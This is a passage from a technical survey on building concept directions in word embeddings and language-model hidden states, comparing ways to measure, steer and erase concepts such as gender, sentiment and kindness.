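Nonlinear traces are harder to remove, as the neural network's 85.0% suggests. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open, and *LEACE* conjectures that no general solution can leave the rest of the data intact. There has been progress on particular datasets. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports fully erasing gender from the biographies while preserving much of the profession information. The trade-off was better with LLaMA and DeepSeek than with BERT.

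### Changing the text instead

All of these methods edit vectors after training, but Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, changed the training text instead. In a random half of the documents, they swapped gendered words such as *man* and *woman*. They also swapped first names, matching each male name with a female one that was about as common and as rarely given to the other sex. In the new text, nurses and captains are male and female about equally often.

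Swapping gendered words alone left the old clusters largely in place. Swapping names as well made the clusters match the old labels 49% less well on average, and the embeddings still did well on word similarity and sentiment. Versions of the swapping approach also beat projection by an average of 19% on analogies that should survive, such as *boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*. This suggests that projection had removed some of the gender that words have by definition. About half of the clustering remained after swapping, probably because swapping names and pronouns doesn't change which topics appear together.

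## Building directions from word pairs inside language models

A word's hidden state in a language model changes with the sentence and the layer, so researchers must choose which vectors to use before subtracting *cruel* from *kind*.

The simplest choice is the input table, because it works just like a word embedding. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used the input tables of three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. For each of 28 scales, such as *kind*–*cruel* and *foolish*–*wise*, they took ten antonym pairs, rescaled the difference between each pair's vectors to length 1, and averaged the results. They then scored 301 words on every scale. The correlation between these scores and people's ratings of the words ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

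So the word-pair method still works on a language model's embedding table. But researchers mostly monitor and steer models at their middle layers, and Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) applied the method there in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*.

### One vector per word

To get a vector for a word, they put it into four short prompts that asked the model to say something about the word, give its associations, say what comes to mind on hearing it, and define it. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each prompt, then averaged the four results. They used layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one, because preliminary tests had shown clear structure in those layers.

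They treated the antonyms in the same way. Each axis, their name for a concept direction, is the average of the differences between the words in ten pairs. Unlike in the 2025 study, they did not rescale the differences before averaging, so a pair whose words are farther apart counts for more.

When hidden states are averaged over the whole prompt, most of the tokens are the same for every word. Llama processes text from left to right, so the tokens before the word have the same hidden states whatever word follows, and they cancel in the subtraction. They cancel exactly only if both prompts have the same number of tokens. If one prompt has 10 tokens and the other 11, the two averages divide the shared part by different numbers, and 1/110 of its sum stays in the difference. That is probably harmless for one pair, but it could add up if the words at one pole consistently have more tokens, as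 they might with *unkind* and *unfair*. Kozlowski and Boutyline got consistent results using only the last token, which avoids this problem.

The procedure produces one vector per word, like a word embedding, so it has the same problem with words that have several meanings. For example, a prompt that asks for associations with *hard* doesn't specify whether the word means "solid" or "difficult".

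### Agreement with human ratings

The ratings come from a survey of 1,750 Americans, which repeated a 1958 study of 360 words and added new scales. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Across the 32 scales that Kozlowski and Boutyline used, the correlation between words' average ratings and their projections ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. The correlations were slightly higher in the small model than in the large one, and two Qwen models gave similar results.

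The middle layers probably match the ratings better than the input tables did. The two studies used different lists of words and scales, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, since the Llama models' tables did somewhat worse than Gemma's.

As with word embeddings, a high correlation between an axis and ratings on its scale does not show that the axis measures that scale in particular. If the *beautiful*–*ugly* axis measures beauty, it should match beauty ratings better than a goodness axis does.

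### The angles between axes

Kozlowski and Boutyline also asked whether the axes are related to each other in the same way that people associate the scales. People who call something soft tend to call it kind too, so the *soft*–*hard* and *kind*–*cruel* axes might point in similar directions.

Correlated scores are not enough to show this, because two perpendicular axes can still give correlated scores if the chosen words lie along a diagonal between them. The cosine between the axes doesn't depend on the words being scored, and it closely followed the correlation between the scales in the survey. In the 2025 study, the correlation between the cosines and the survey correlations had been 0.76.

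The researchers then applied PCA to the 32 axes. The top three components accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. If the axes were all perpendicular and equally long, each component would account for 1/32 of the variation, and the top three would account for 9.4%.

If the axes have equal length, the 45% share implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.22 between them, and the 33% share implies at least 0.15. Random directions in spaces of this size would have values of 0.018 and 0.011. But random directions are a weak baseline, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so even axes built from arbitrary words would overlap somewhat. A stricter baseline would assign the antonyms to poles at random and rebuild the axes.

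Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that three dimensions capture most of people's ratings on such scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In the Llama models, the top component corresponded closely to evaluation. The second and third didn't individually match their human counterparts well, but the three-dimensional spaces were very similar. In the Gemma tables, the second component was closer to vividness than to potency, with *blank*–*colorful* and *bland*–*savory* contributing most.

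The strong evaluation component suggests that a *kind*–*cruel* axis measures much of the same thing as *good*–*bad*, even if each word pair is well chosen.

### Steering and spillover

A projection that matches human ratings shows that researchers can read the concept from the hidden states, but the model might never use that information. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the hidden states to test whether the axes affect the model's answers.

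They asked the model whether it associates a word such as *piano* more with *beautiful* or with *ugly*, and began its reply with "I find piano to be more". They then compared the probabilities of the two adjectives as the next word. In the steered runs, they changed the hidden state w of the word *piano* to

w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ f

where f is an axis rescaled to length 1. The added vector is a third as long as the hidden state. If w has no component along f, this turns it by about 18 degrees. In trials, steering at this strength influenced the answers without making the model incoherent.

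They made the change at one layer and only where *piano* appears. The model predicts the adjective from the last token, so steering there could simply make the word *beautiful* more likely. When the change is made at *piano*, its effect on the adjective has to pass through the model's processing of *piano*.

Spillover is the change on one scale when the steering follows the axis of another. Some spillover follows from the geometry. If g is the unit vector of a second axis, the word's projection onto it changes by

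w′ · g − w · g = 0.33 ‖w‖ cos(f, g)

Pushing *piano* towards *beautiful* therefore also moves it towards *soft* if the two axes have a positive cosine. The model's answers shifted in the same way, which the geometry alone didn't guarantee, since the answers might not have depended on either projection. The spillover grew with the cosine between the two axes and tended to reverse direction when the cosine was negative. The 2025 study had found the same pattern after changing words' entries in the input table, with shifts of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model.

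This is much better evidence than any correlation with ratings that the model uses something like these axes. It doesn't prove that the model normally relies on them, because the added vector may produce hidden states that ordinary text never does. Removing the hidden states' component along an axis and checking whether the answers get worse would test that more directly.

Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effect of steering on the intended scale was also about ten times weaker. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model resists steering in general. Their explanation fits the numbers better than the idea that larger models keep their concepts more separate, since greater separation would reduce spillover without weakening the intended effect. The cosines were somewhat lower in the large model, but not by nearly enough to explain a tenfold drop.

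However, the "resistance" may partly reflect how the researchers measured the effect. When a model is almost certain of its answer, even a large push changes the probability very little. This happened in the smaller Qwen model, where many spillover effects looked close to zero until the researchers measured them in logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The choice of layer may also matter. By layer 40, information from the original version of *piano* has had many chances to pass to later tokens, and changing *piano* then cannot remove what has already passed. Layer choice can't fully explain the resistance, though, because the effects in the 2025 study were also strongest in the smallest model, even though that study made the change before the first layer.

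Someone who wants to steer a single concept can use the cosines between the axes to estimate the side effects with little computation. Making the axes perpendicular may reduce these effects but may not remove them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions still weakened the other in later layers.

### One concept, two directions

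The vector that best measures a concept can differ from the one that best changes it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses counterfactual pairs to show why. Each pair is two outputs that differ only in the concept of interest, such as *king* and *queen* for gender.

At its last layer, a language model turns the text so far into a context vector λ. It also has an output vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to the exponential of λ · γ. If we divide the probability of *queen* by that of *king* and take the logarithm, everything else cancels:

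log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

This closely resembles the formula for word2vec, where the difference between two word vectors also gives a log ratio of probabilities. If all male–female pairs differ along the same line, that line is the direction for reading how strongly any context favours the female word.

To change the output, we add a vector to λ. Adding the reading direction for gender would raise the odds of *queen*, but it might also change other features of the output. Suppose the reading direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for capital letters is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 and of a capitalised word by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the log-odds of a female word by 0.8 and doesn't change those of a capitalised word. The ideal steering direction for a concept is therefore perpendicular to the reading directions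 of all other concepts, and it can be quite different from the concept's own reading direction.

Park and colleagues use pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," to define the steering direction. The two contexts must differ only in how likely they make male and female words. The researchers admit that such pairs are hard to find, so they derive the steering direction from the word pairs instead, which requires an inner product.

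### Which inner product?

Word-embedding research mostly takes the ordinary inner product for granted. Park and colleagues point out that a language model's training doesn't determine which inner product to use. In the example above, we could double the second entry of every output vector and halve the second entry of every context vector. Every product λ · γ would stay the same, and so would every prediction, but the cosine between the two reading directions would fall from 0.6 to 0.35. A cosine of 0.6 between concepts therefore depends partly on how this particular model stores its numbers.

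They propose to choose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely. A word can be male or female in both French and English, for instance, so gender and language should be perpendicular. They assume that for a random word from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept says nothing about its value on another. With one further choice that the theory leaves open, this gives

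⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The steering direction is then Σ⁻¹ times the reading direction. Using this inner product amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of the 27 concepts tested had a shared direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Adding the male–female steering direction after "Long live the" made *queen* the most likely next word, and steering towards female words didn't change how likely *king* was relative to *King*. However, most of the concepts were grammatical forms or translations. *Small*–*big* was one of the few that resembled the opposites in a psychological survey, so the results provide little evidence about concepts such as kindness or honesty.

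In the 2025 study of input tables, whitening reduced agreement with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between concepts is part of their meaning. But this test may favour overlap. If people's ratings of kindness partly reflect general goodness, an axis that also captures goodness will match them better than a pure one. A researcher who wants to know how a model associates concepts should probably leave the overlap in, while one who wants to change only kindness has good reason to remove it.

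A more damaging criticism comes from *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post about this paper and its sequel. After whitening, words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Meaningless categories, such as one containing *toaster*, *penguin* and *cactus*, gave similar results, and so did random, untrained output vectors. So perpendicular concepts in a whitened space are weak evidence about what the model has learned. This leaves little support for whitening as a replacement for the ordinary inner product, though it doesn't refute the argument that the ordinary one is arbitrary.

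*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether whitening helps carry a concept from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the true covariance matrix did no better than whitening with a fake one that had the same eigenvalues but random directions (p = 0.95). Any benefit must therefore come from damping high-variance directions, whatever those directions mean.

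They also found that the same word pairs give different directions in different parts of a model. In the output table, the pair differences lay mainly along directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot, but in the final layer's hidden states they lay mainly along directions in which it varies little. This held in all 17 models, and in 13 of them the pattern was stronger than for random directions. We would expect something like this from Park and colleagues' formula, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the components with high variance. A direction from the output table is therefore a poor substitute for one from the hidden states.

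None of this settles which inner product to use in the middle layers, which Park and colleagues didn't study. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which results depend on that choice. The mean difference doesn't need an inner product, but cosines and PCA do. The paper shows that cosines between the query and key vectors inside an attention layer have no fixed meaning, because their angles can change without changing the function the model computes. These changes don't affect the hidden states passed between layers, so the result doesn't undermine the cosines that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured.

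### From word pairs to prompt pairs

Word pairs can express only some of the concepts people care about. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that Park and colleagues' method needs pairs of single tokens, and that truthfulness has no such pair. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite, though researchers have found a feature for it in a language model. Even the pair *king* and *queen* is ambiguous, because the words can refer to playing cards instead of genders.

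Prompts can express almost anything, but two prompts can differ in many more ways than two words can. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as differences that can end up in the resulting direction.

The answer format can add an unwanted difference that is easy to overlook. In a multiple-choice question about honesty, one prompt might end with A for the honest answer and the other with B for the dishonest one. If A always marks the honest answer, the mean difference includes the difference between the two letters. Swapping the letters in half of the questions cancels the letter difference in the mean but not in PCA, as with word frequency.

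A direction built from two opposite instructions could also partly measure refusal, since a model may be inclined to refuse when told to be cruel but not when told to be kind. Subtracting *cruel* from *kind* seems less exposed to this problem, because neither word is an instruction.

The choice of sentences matters even when the researcher only wants a vector for a word. Lucy and colleagues used BERT to rebuild the WordNet directions described earlier, starting with up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective. They hid the adjective in each sentence, had BERT predict it, and dropped the sentences where antonyms were more likely than synonyms. Of the rest, they kept the 100 where synonyms were most likely. "The soup is ___" would be a poor sentence for *hot*, for example, because *cold* fits just as well.

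In the same leave-one-out test, the missing adjective's average cosine with the direction was 0.133 with the selected sentences, 0.111 with random ones and 0.101 with GloVe, where a cosine counts as positive if the adjective falls on the correct side. The BERT figures also depend on rescaling every column of its vectors to the same mean and spread. Without that step, random sentences scored 0.084, which is worse than GloVe. Hidden states can therefore beat a word embedding, but the result depends on how their vectors are processed.

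Another approach is to keep the sentences as uniform as possible. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, did this for Spanish and French, where grammatical gender mixes with the meaning of words. They placed about 6,000 inanimate nouns per language into ten neutral templates, which mention or describe the noun without adding much content. Directions from the templates separated grammatical gender from meaning better than directions from Wikipedia sentences. The difference between the masculine and feminine averages also beat two kinds of trained classifier. Templates remove differences in topic, but researchers still have to check that the resulting directions work on ordinary text.

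### Building the contrasts automatically

AutoLexSteer is an attempt to control these differences without writing the prompts by hand. It contrasts prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues. For steering from *treasury* to *bank*, one prompt gives the clues *money*, *finance*, *teller* and *account*, and the other gives *money*, *finance*, *bonds* and *reserve*. The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject, while the remaining clues point to *bank* in the first prompt and *treasury* in the second.

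The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a target word and look for related words in WordNet.
2. Have GPT-4o discard synonyms and words from other domains.
3. Have it write 500 pairs of clue lists for the target and each remaining word.
4. Drop pairs that give the answer away, differ in length by more than two tokens, fail a second check by GPT-4o, can't be told apart from the model's hidden states or nearly repeat another pair. About 130 remain.
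5. Subtract the hidden states at the last token of each pair and average the differences.

The contrasts are between neighbours in meaning, not opposites, but the shared associations cancel in the same way.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 target words by having Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences. GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 2, how clearly each completion moved to the target word. The clue-based directions scored 1.28 on sentences that called for the target and 0.66 on sentences that called for the related word. They scored 0.18 on unrelated sentences, so they mostly didn't change other subjects. Directions from the model's input table scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24 on the same three types of sentence, and they made the text much less fluent.

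Directions from the input table did poorly here, but word pairs may not be the problem. The researchers added the difference between two table entries at layer 11, where the model may represent words quite differently. The 2025 study added table directions to the table itself, where they worked. A fairer test would compare the clue lists with pair differences taken from hidden states at the same layer, as Kozlowski and Boutyline take them.

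Averaging the directions from five related words raised the score on the target's own sentences to 1.46. It also helped with related words not used to build the direction, where the score was 0.59. The individual directions had cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4 with one another, and Wang and colleagues suggest that related words share a local subspace. The result on unused words is better evidence for this than the cosines, which are no evidence on their own because all five directions lead to the same target. If the target and the five words were all equally similar to one another, the cosines would be 0.5 whatever the words meant.

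The method also worked for behaviour. Clue lists for *refusal* and *honest*, contrasted with words such as *comply* and *sycophantic*, gave directions that made the model decline more harmful requests and correct more mistaken users. On these prompts, the refusal score rose from 0.46 to 1.66 and the honesty score from 0.39 to 1.54. Contrastive Activation Addition, which used multiple-choice questions about the behaviours, reached 1.36 for refusal and 1.24 for honesty, and it caused about twice as much unwanted refusal and disagreement on harmless prompts. Rather surprisingly, guessing the word *honest* activates something that makes a model more honest. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they chose the contrasting words by hand.

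### Gender directions in language models

The 2016 gender direction has successors in language models, but some of them no longer start from *she* and *he*. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, built gender directions for eight models from sentences that ChatGPT had written with gendered language. They asked each model which gender a sentence described and measured

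s = P(female words) − P(male words)

for its next word. Lists such as *she*, *woman* and *girl* served only to compute this score. The direction itself came from the hidden states at the last token. They compared the plain mean difference between female and male sentences with a weighted version, which gives more weight to sentences with extreme scores and measures each pole from the average of neutral sentences.

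*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used the same method to audit models, and added a race direction built from texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Like the directions built from first names, this direction relies on a proxy for race. It separates two dialects, and a model may respond differently to a dialect than to a person's race.

Cyberey and colleagues then tested reading and changing separately. To test reading, they computed the correlation r between a sentence's projection onto the direction and the model's score s. To test changing, they subtracted the component along the direction at one layer while the model ran. This is the 2016 neutralize step without the rescaling. They measured the remaining bias as the root mean square of s, which is 0 when female and male words are equally likely for every sentence.

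| Model | Bias before | Plain: r | Plain: bias after | Weighted: r | Weighted: bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
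| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weighted version was as good or better almost everywhere. But both versions use the same sentences, so we can't tell from this comparison whether *she*–*he* and similar pairs would have done better or worse.

The table only weakly supports Cyberey and colleagues' claim that r is a good indicator of how well the intervention works. For the weighted directions, the correlation between r and the drop in bias is about 0.47, which could easily be chance with eight models. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo both have an r of 0.98 and start with the same bias, yet removing the direction leaves half of the bias in Llama and almost none in Mistral Nemo. So even a direction that predicts a model's answers nearly perfectly may give only partial control over them. Llama may also encode gender along other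 directions, as debiased word embeddings did, or its later layers may recover gender from what remains.

A direction can also rank new texts well but have its zero point in the wrong place. When the researchers applied the direction for Qwen 1.8B to a different task, filling in pronouns in sentences about people at work, the projections still had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's bias. But most sentences fell on the female side, including many where the model favoured male pronouns, and removing the component corrected the bias in those sentences too little. Strengthening the intervention didn't help. It worked much better after the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of a third of the new sentences, which improved the position of the zero point.

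## Choosing the other pole: an opposite, a neutral word or an average

Most of the directions so far came from subtracting a word's opposite. A direction for kindness could also come from subtracting a neutral word, or the average of many unrelated words, from *kind*. All three methods remove what *kind* shares with words in general, but the resulting directions can differ greatly.

### Measuring both words from a neutral point

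Let o be a point with no particular position on the concept, such as the average vector of some neutral words. Write u = a − o and v = b − o for the positions of two opposites relative to it. Then

a − b = (a − o) − (b − o) = u − v

Subtracting one opposite from the other cancels the neutral point and leaves u − v. Subtracting a neutral word instead leaves u, so the two baselines differ in whether v is subtracted as well.

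Suppose the first entry of a word's vector measures how positive the word is, and the second measures how strongly it expresses an opinion. If *wonderful* is u = (1, 1) and *awful* is v = (−1, 1), subtracting them cancels the opinion part and gives u − v = (2, 0), which is pure positivity. Subtracting a neutral word at (0, 0) from *wonderful* instead gives (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from pure positivity. *Awful* and the neutral word both score 0 on that direction.

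Suppose the first entry of each vector is kindness and the second is violence, with *kind* at u = (1, 0) and *cruel* at v = (0, 1). *Cruel* then adds violence instead of reversing kindness. Subtracting *cruel* from *kind* gives u − v = (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the kindness direction, while subtracting a neutral baseline gives that direction exactly. With *cruel* as the baseline, a word such as *battle*, at (0, 1), would score as low as *cruel*.

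No calculation on the three points a, b and o can show which baseline is better, because turning the first picture by 45 degrees and shrinking it gives the second. The cosine between u and v, for example, is zero in both cases. It measures only how much the choice matters. If u and v are equally long, the two candidate directions are the same at a cosine of −1, and are 30 degrees apart at −0.5, 45 at 0 and 60 at 0.5. Choosing between them requires other words, such as *battle*, that have the side property without the concept.

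### Marked and unmarked words

Opposite words are rarely mirror images of each other. *Male* and *female*, for example, both fall on the female side of the 2016 gender direction. If they were mirror images, and if zero on that direction were neutral, they would have equal scores with opposite signs. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" than "male quarterback", so the contexts of both words partly reflect cases where a person's gender is unusual for the role.

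The equalize step subtracts the pair's midpoint before rescaling because the embedding could otherwise no longer complete "father is to male as mother is to female". But centring makes the two words symmetric by putting zero halfway between them, and a neutral word may not fall there.

Linguists distinguish between marked and unmarked words, which helps to predict which opposites will be lopsided. "How tall is she?" is a normal question about anyone, while "How short is she?" suggests that she is short. *Tall* is the unmarked word, which also names the whole scale, and *short* is the marked one. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention *actor* and *actress* as a similar case, with *actress* as the marked form.

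The unmarked word in a pair, such as *tall*, has many neutral uses ("five feet tall"), which should pull its vector towards the neutral point. Suppose *tall* is at 0.5 on a height axis and *short* is at −1. Their difference still points the right way, but their midpoint is −0.25, so a word for someone of average height, at 0, would fall on the tall side. *Tall* may also appear in measurement contexts that *short* doesn't. Subtracting the vectors wouldn't remove the effect of those contexts, so *inches* could score as a tall word. For *actress* − *actor*, the supposed opposite is close to neutral, because people use *actor* for both sexes.

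One remedy is to measure each pole relative to neutral texts and rescale both to length 1 before subtracting. Cyberey and colleagues do this for their weighted gender directions. They count a sentence as neutral if the model's probabilities for female and male words differ by at most 0.05. With neither the rescaling nor the weights, the neutral point would cancel again in the subtraction.

Suppose one pole is three times as far from neutral as the other, with u = (1, 1) and v = (−3, 3). The plain difference is (4, −2), which is 27 degrees off the first axis. If both vectors are first rescaled to unit length, their second entries cancel and the difference is (1.41, 0). In Qwen 7B, the plain mean difference put some male sentences on the female side, and the weighted version tracked the model's answers better. However, Cyberey and colleagues introduced the weights and the neutral point together,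 so the improvement could come from either change.

### Subtracting an average

Many concepts have no opposite at all. It is hard to say what the opposite of a fantasy story would be, or of a trumpet. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the average hidden state of a broad sample of training text. They start from the fact that hidden states are not spread evenly around zero but share a large offset b. The hidden states for a set of texts with some property f are then

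xᵢ = αᵢf + b + rᵢ

where αᵢ is how strongly text i shows the property and rᵢ is whatever is peculiar to it. Over many texts the rᵢ average out, which leaves a multiple of f plus b. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves f.

The offset can hide the differences between averages. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the tokens most strongly associated with each average. Without centring, the top five words were the same for all three genres, and included *unthinkable*, *enormous* and *fateful*. With centring, the top words for fantasy included *enchanted* and *mystical*, and those for sports included *victorious* and *cheering*.

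They also used the method to make GPT-J perform simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by adding a vector averaged from examples of the task. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating into French. Antonyms improved little, and centring did not help at every layer.

These results show that subtracting an average is better than subtracting nothing. Grand and colleagues had found something similar in word embeddings, where projecting onto one pole alone was almost useless. But the results don't show that an average is better than an opposite, because the opposite's hidden states also contain b, so subtracting them removes it just as well. Jorgensen and colleagues compared an average with an opposite in one experiment, which steered GPT-2 Small's continuations of toxic comments. A centred average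 of loving texts made the continuations less toxic than *Love* − *Hate* did. But the average came from a whole dataset and *Love* − *Hate* from one pair of prompts, so the choice of baseline may have had little to do with the difference in toxicity.

Studies of whether models can detect concepts that researchers add to their hidden states now commonly use an average as the other pole. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracts the mean over other random words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does the same for 500 concepts, with a fixed baseline of 100 unrelated nouns. The cosine between two of its vectors averages 0.032, so the baseline evidently removes most of what the words share. But the standard deviation is 0.281, about twenty times that of random directions in 5,376 dimensions,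 so many pairs still overlap substantially. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses 50 baseline words for plain nouns such as *trumpets*, but contrasting examples for more complex concepts.

Sometimes the average includes the concept's own examples. When no matched counterpart is available, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) subtracts the mean of the full dataset. This is harmless. If the examples of the concept make up a share p of the data, then

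mean of concept − mean of everything = (1 − p) · (mean of concept − mean of the rest)

so the direction is the same and only the length changes.

The choice of the other concepts in the average matters more, because the average is neutral only if they balance out. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) builds each of eight emotion directions by subtracting the mean of the other seven. Suppose a list of eight emotions had five unpleasant ones at −1 on a scale of pleasantness, two pleasant ones at 1, and surprise, which is neutral, at 0. The mean of the seven emotions other than surprise would be −0.43, so subtracting it would give the surprise direction a pleasantness of 0.43 instead of 0.

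Some researchers also remove directions in which neutral texts vary. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) runs PCA on 40 neutral stories, takes enough components to explain half of the variance, and removes them from each emotion vector. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* does this with 12,810 neutral examples, but warns that the step may also discard information about sentiment. Texts labelled neutral can still differ slightly in mood, and removing a component that captures those differences would also remove some of the emotion. If the PCA subtracts the mean first, its components describe how neutral texts differ rather than what they share, so this step can't replace subtracting an average.

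### A direct comparison

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*. They wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts and varied only what each sentence expressed. In the film example, the positive sentence describes a film as wonderfully engaging and the negative sentence describes it as painfully dull. One neutral version is "I watched the film in the evening", and in the other the speaker has no strong feelings. They computed the mean difference from each baseline in five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

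To compare the directions, they scaled them to the same length, added each one to the hidden states of sentences on new topics, and measured the change in the standardised score of a linear classifier that separates the two poles. For the same kind of difference on new topics, they also measured what share of its squared length lay along each direction. The table averages both results over the five models.

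| Concept | Baseline | Change in score | Captured on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Negative opinion | 0.29 | 28% |
| | Plain description | 0.07 | 42% |
| | No strong feelings | 0.06 | 71% |
| Left-leaning policy | Right-leaning policy | 0.38 | 13% |
| | Plain description | 0.03 | 61% |
| | Undecided | 0.06 | 59% |
| Depression | Flourishing | 0.22 | 24% |
| | Ordinary functioning | 0.09 | 32% |
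| | Explicit absence of the symptom | 0.03 | 67% |

Subtracting the opposite changed the score about five times as much as subtracting a neutral text (0.294 against 0.055 overall). In Qwen, the left-leaning direction with a neutral baseline moved the score slightly to the right. The test favours opposites because the classifier learned to separate those two poles, though most people also want a sentiment direction to separate them.

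The ratio gives a rough idea of the geometry. If the poles are symmetric about the neutral texts and the classifier ignores what the poles share, a ratio of about 0.19 corresponds to u = (0.19, 0.98) and v = (−0.19, 0.98). The cosine between u and v is then 0.93, so praise and complaint lie in nearly the same direction from a neutral sentence, as in the *wonderful*–*awful* case but more extreme. The neutral baseline therefore gives a direction 79 degrees from the one that separates the poles.

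The last column runs in exactly the opposite order within each concept. Directions with a neutral baseline carried over better to new topics, probably because the difference between having a view and being undecided is much the same for every policy, while the difference between left and right depends on the policy. Consistency across topics is normally a merit, but it is a poor way to choose a baseline, because the neutral baseline gives a direction for holding an opinion rather than for which opinion it is.

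Fine-tuned models show a similar pattern. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained a model towards each of 24 traits and measured how its hidden states shifted from the original model's. All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that are opposites in behaviour. A shared effect of fine-tuning makes up about half of each shift's length, which alone would give two unrelated traits a cosine of about 0.27. Subtracting one trained model's hidden states from another's would cancel this shared part, but the traits' remaining shifts still wouldn't point in opposite directions. Even for the pair with the lowest cosine, the remaining shifts would have a cosine of about −0.25, compared with −1 for exact opposites.

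Opposites are less suitable for strengthening whatever view a text already expresses. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), an earlier paper by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, adding positive minus negative to Gemma 2 2B won 64% of comparisons on positive prompts but 16% on negative ones. Reversing the vector gave 21% and 72%. (There they call such a vector "unipolar", but in the later paper they call the same contrast "bipolar", so it is safer to check what a researcher subtracted than to rely on the label.)

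Subtracting a neutral text doesn't solve this problem. In the later paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pushed each hidden state away from the midpoint of the two groups used to build the direction. When the groups were opposites, this strengthened both poles on average in all 30 conditions, though in only 38 of 60 separate tests. When the groups were one pole and a neutral text, it strengthened both poles in 4 of the 30 conditions. When they averaged both poles and subtracted the neutral text, it never strengthened both, because the two poles nearly always fell on the same side of the midpoint and so moved the same way. This is bound to happen if both poles are equally far from the neutral text.

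All of these changes are in classifier scores. The researchers also tested generated text, but without a neutral baseline, so it remains unclear how much the choice of pole affects what a model writes.

### Negative examples and their variety

Text that doesn't praise someone might insult them, show indifference or discuss an unrelated topic. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* that this variety can weaken a steering vector. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state with a few active features out of many thousands, most of which people can roughly interpret. They subtracted the average features of undesired examples from those of desired ones, kept the largest positive and negative differences, and built a steering vector to produce those differences.

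For praise, the positive features were mostly about encouragement, admiration and good wishes, while the negative ones covered scepticism, crime, sarcasm, fatigue and possessive pronouns. Including negative features often made steering worse, and the choice of undesired examples strongly affected which ones appeared. Soo and colleagues therefore used only positive features.

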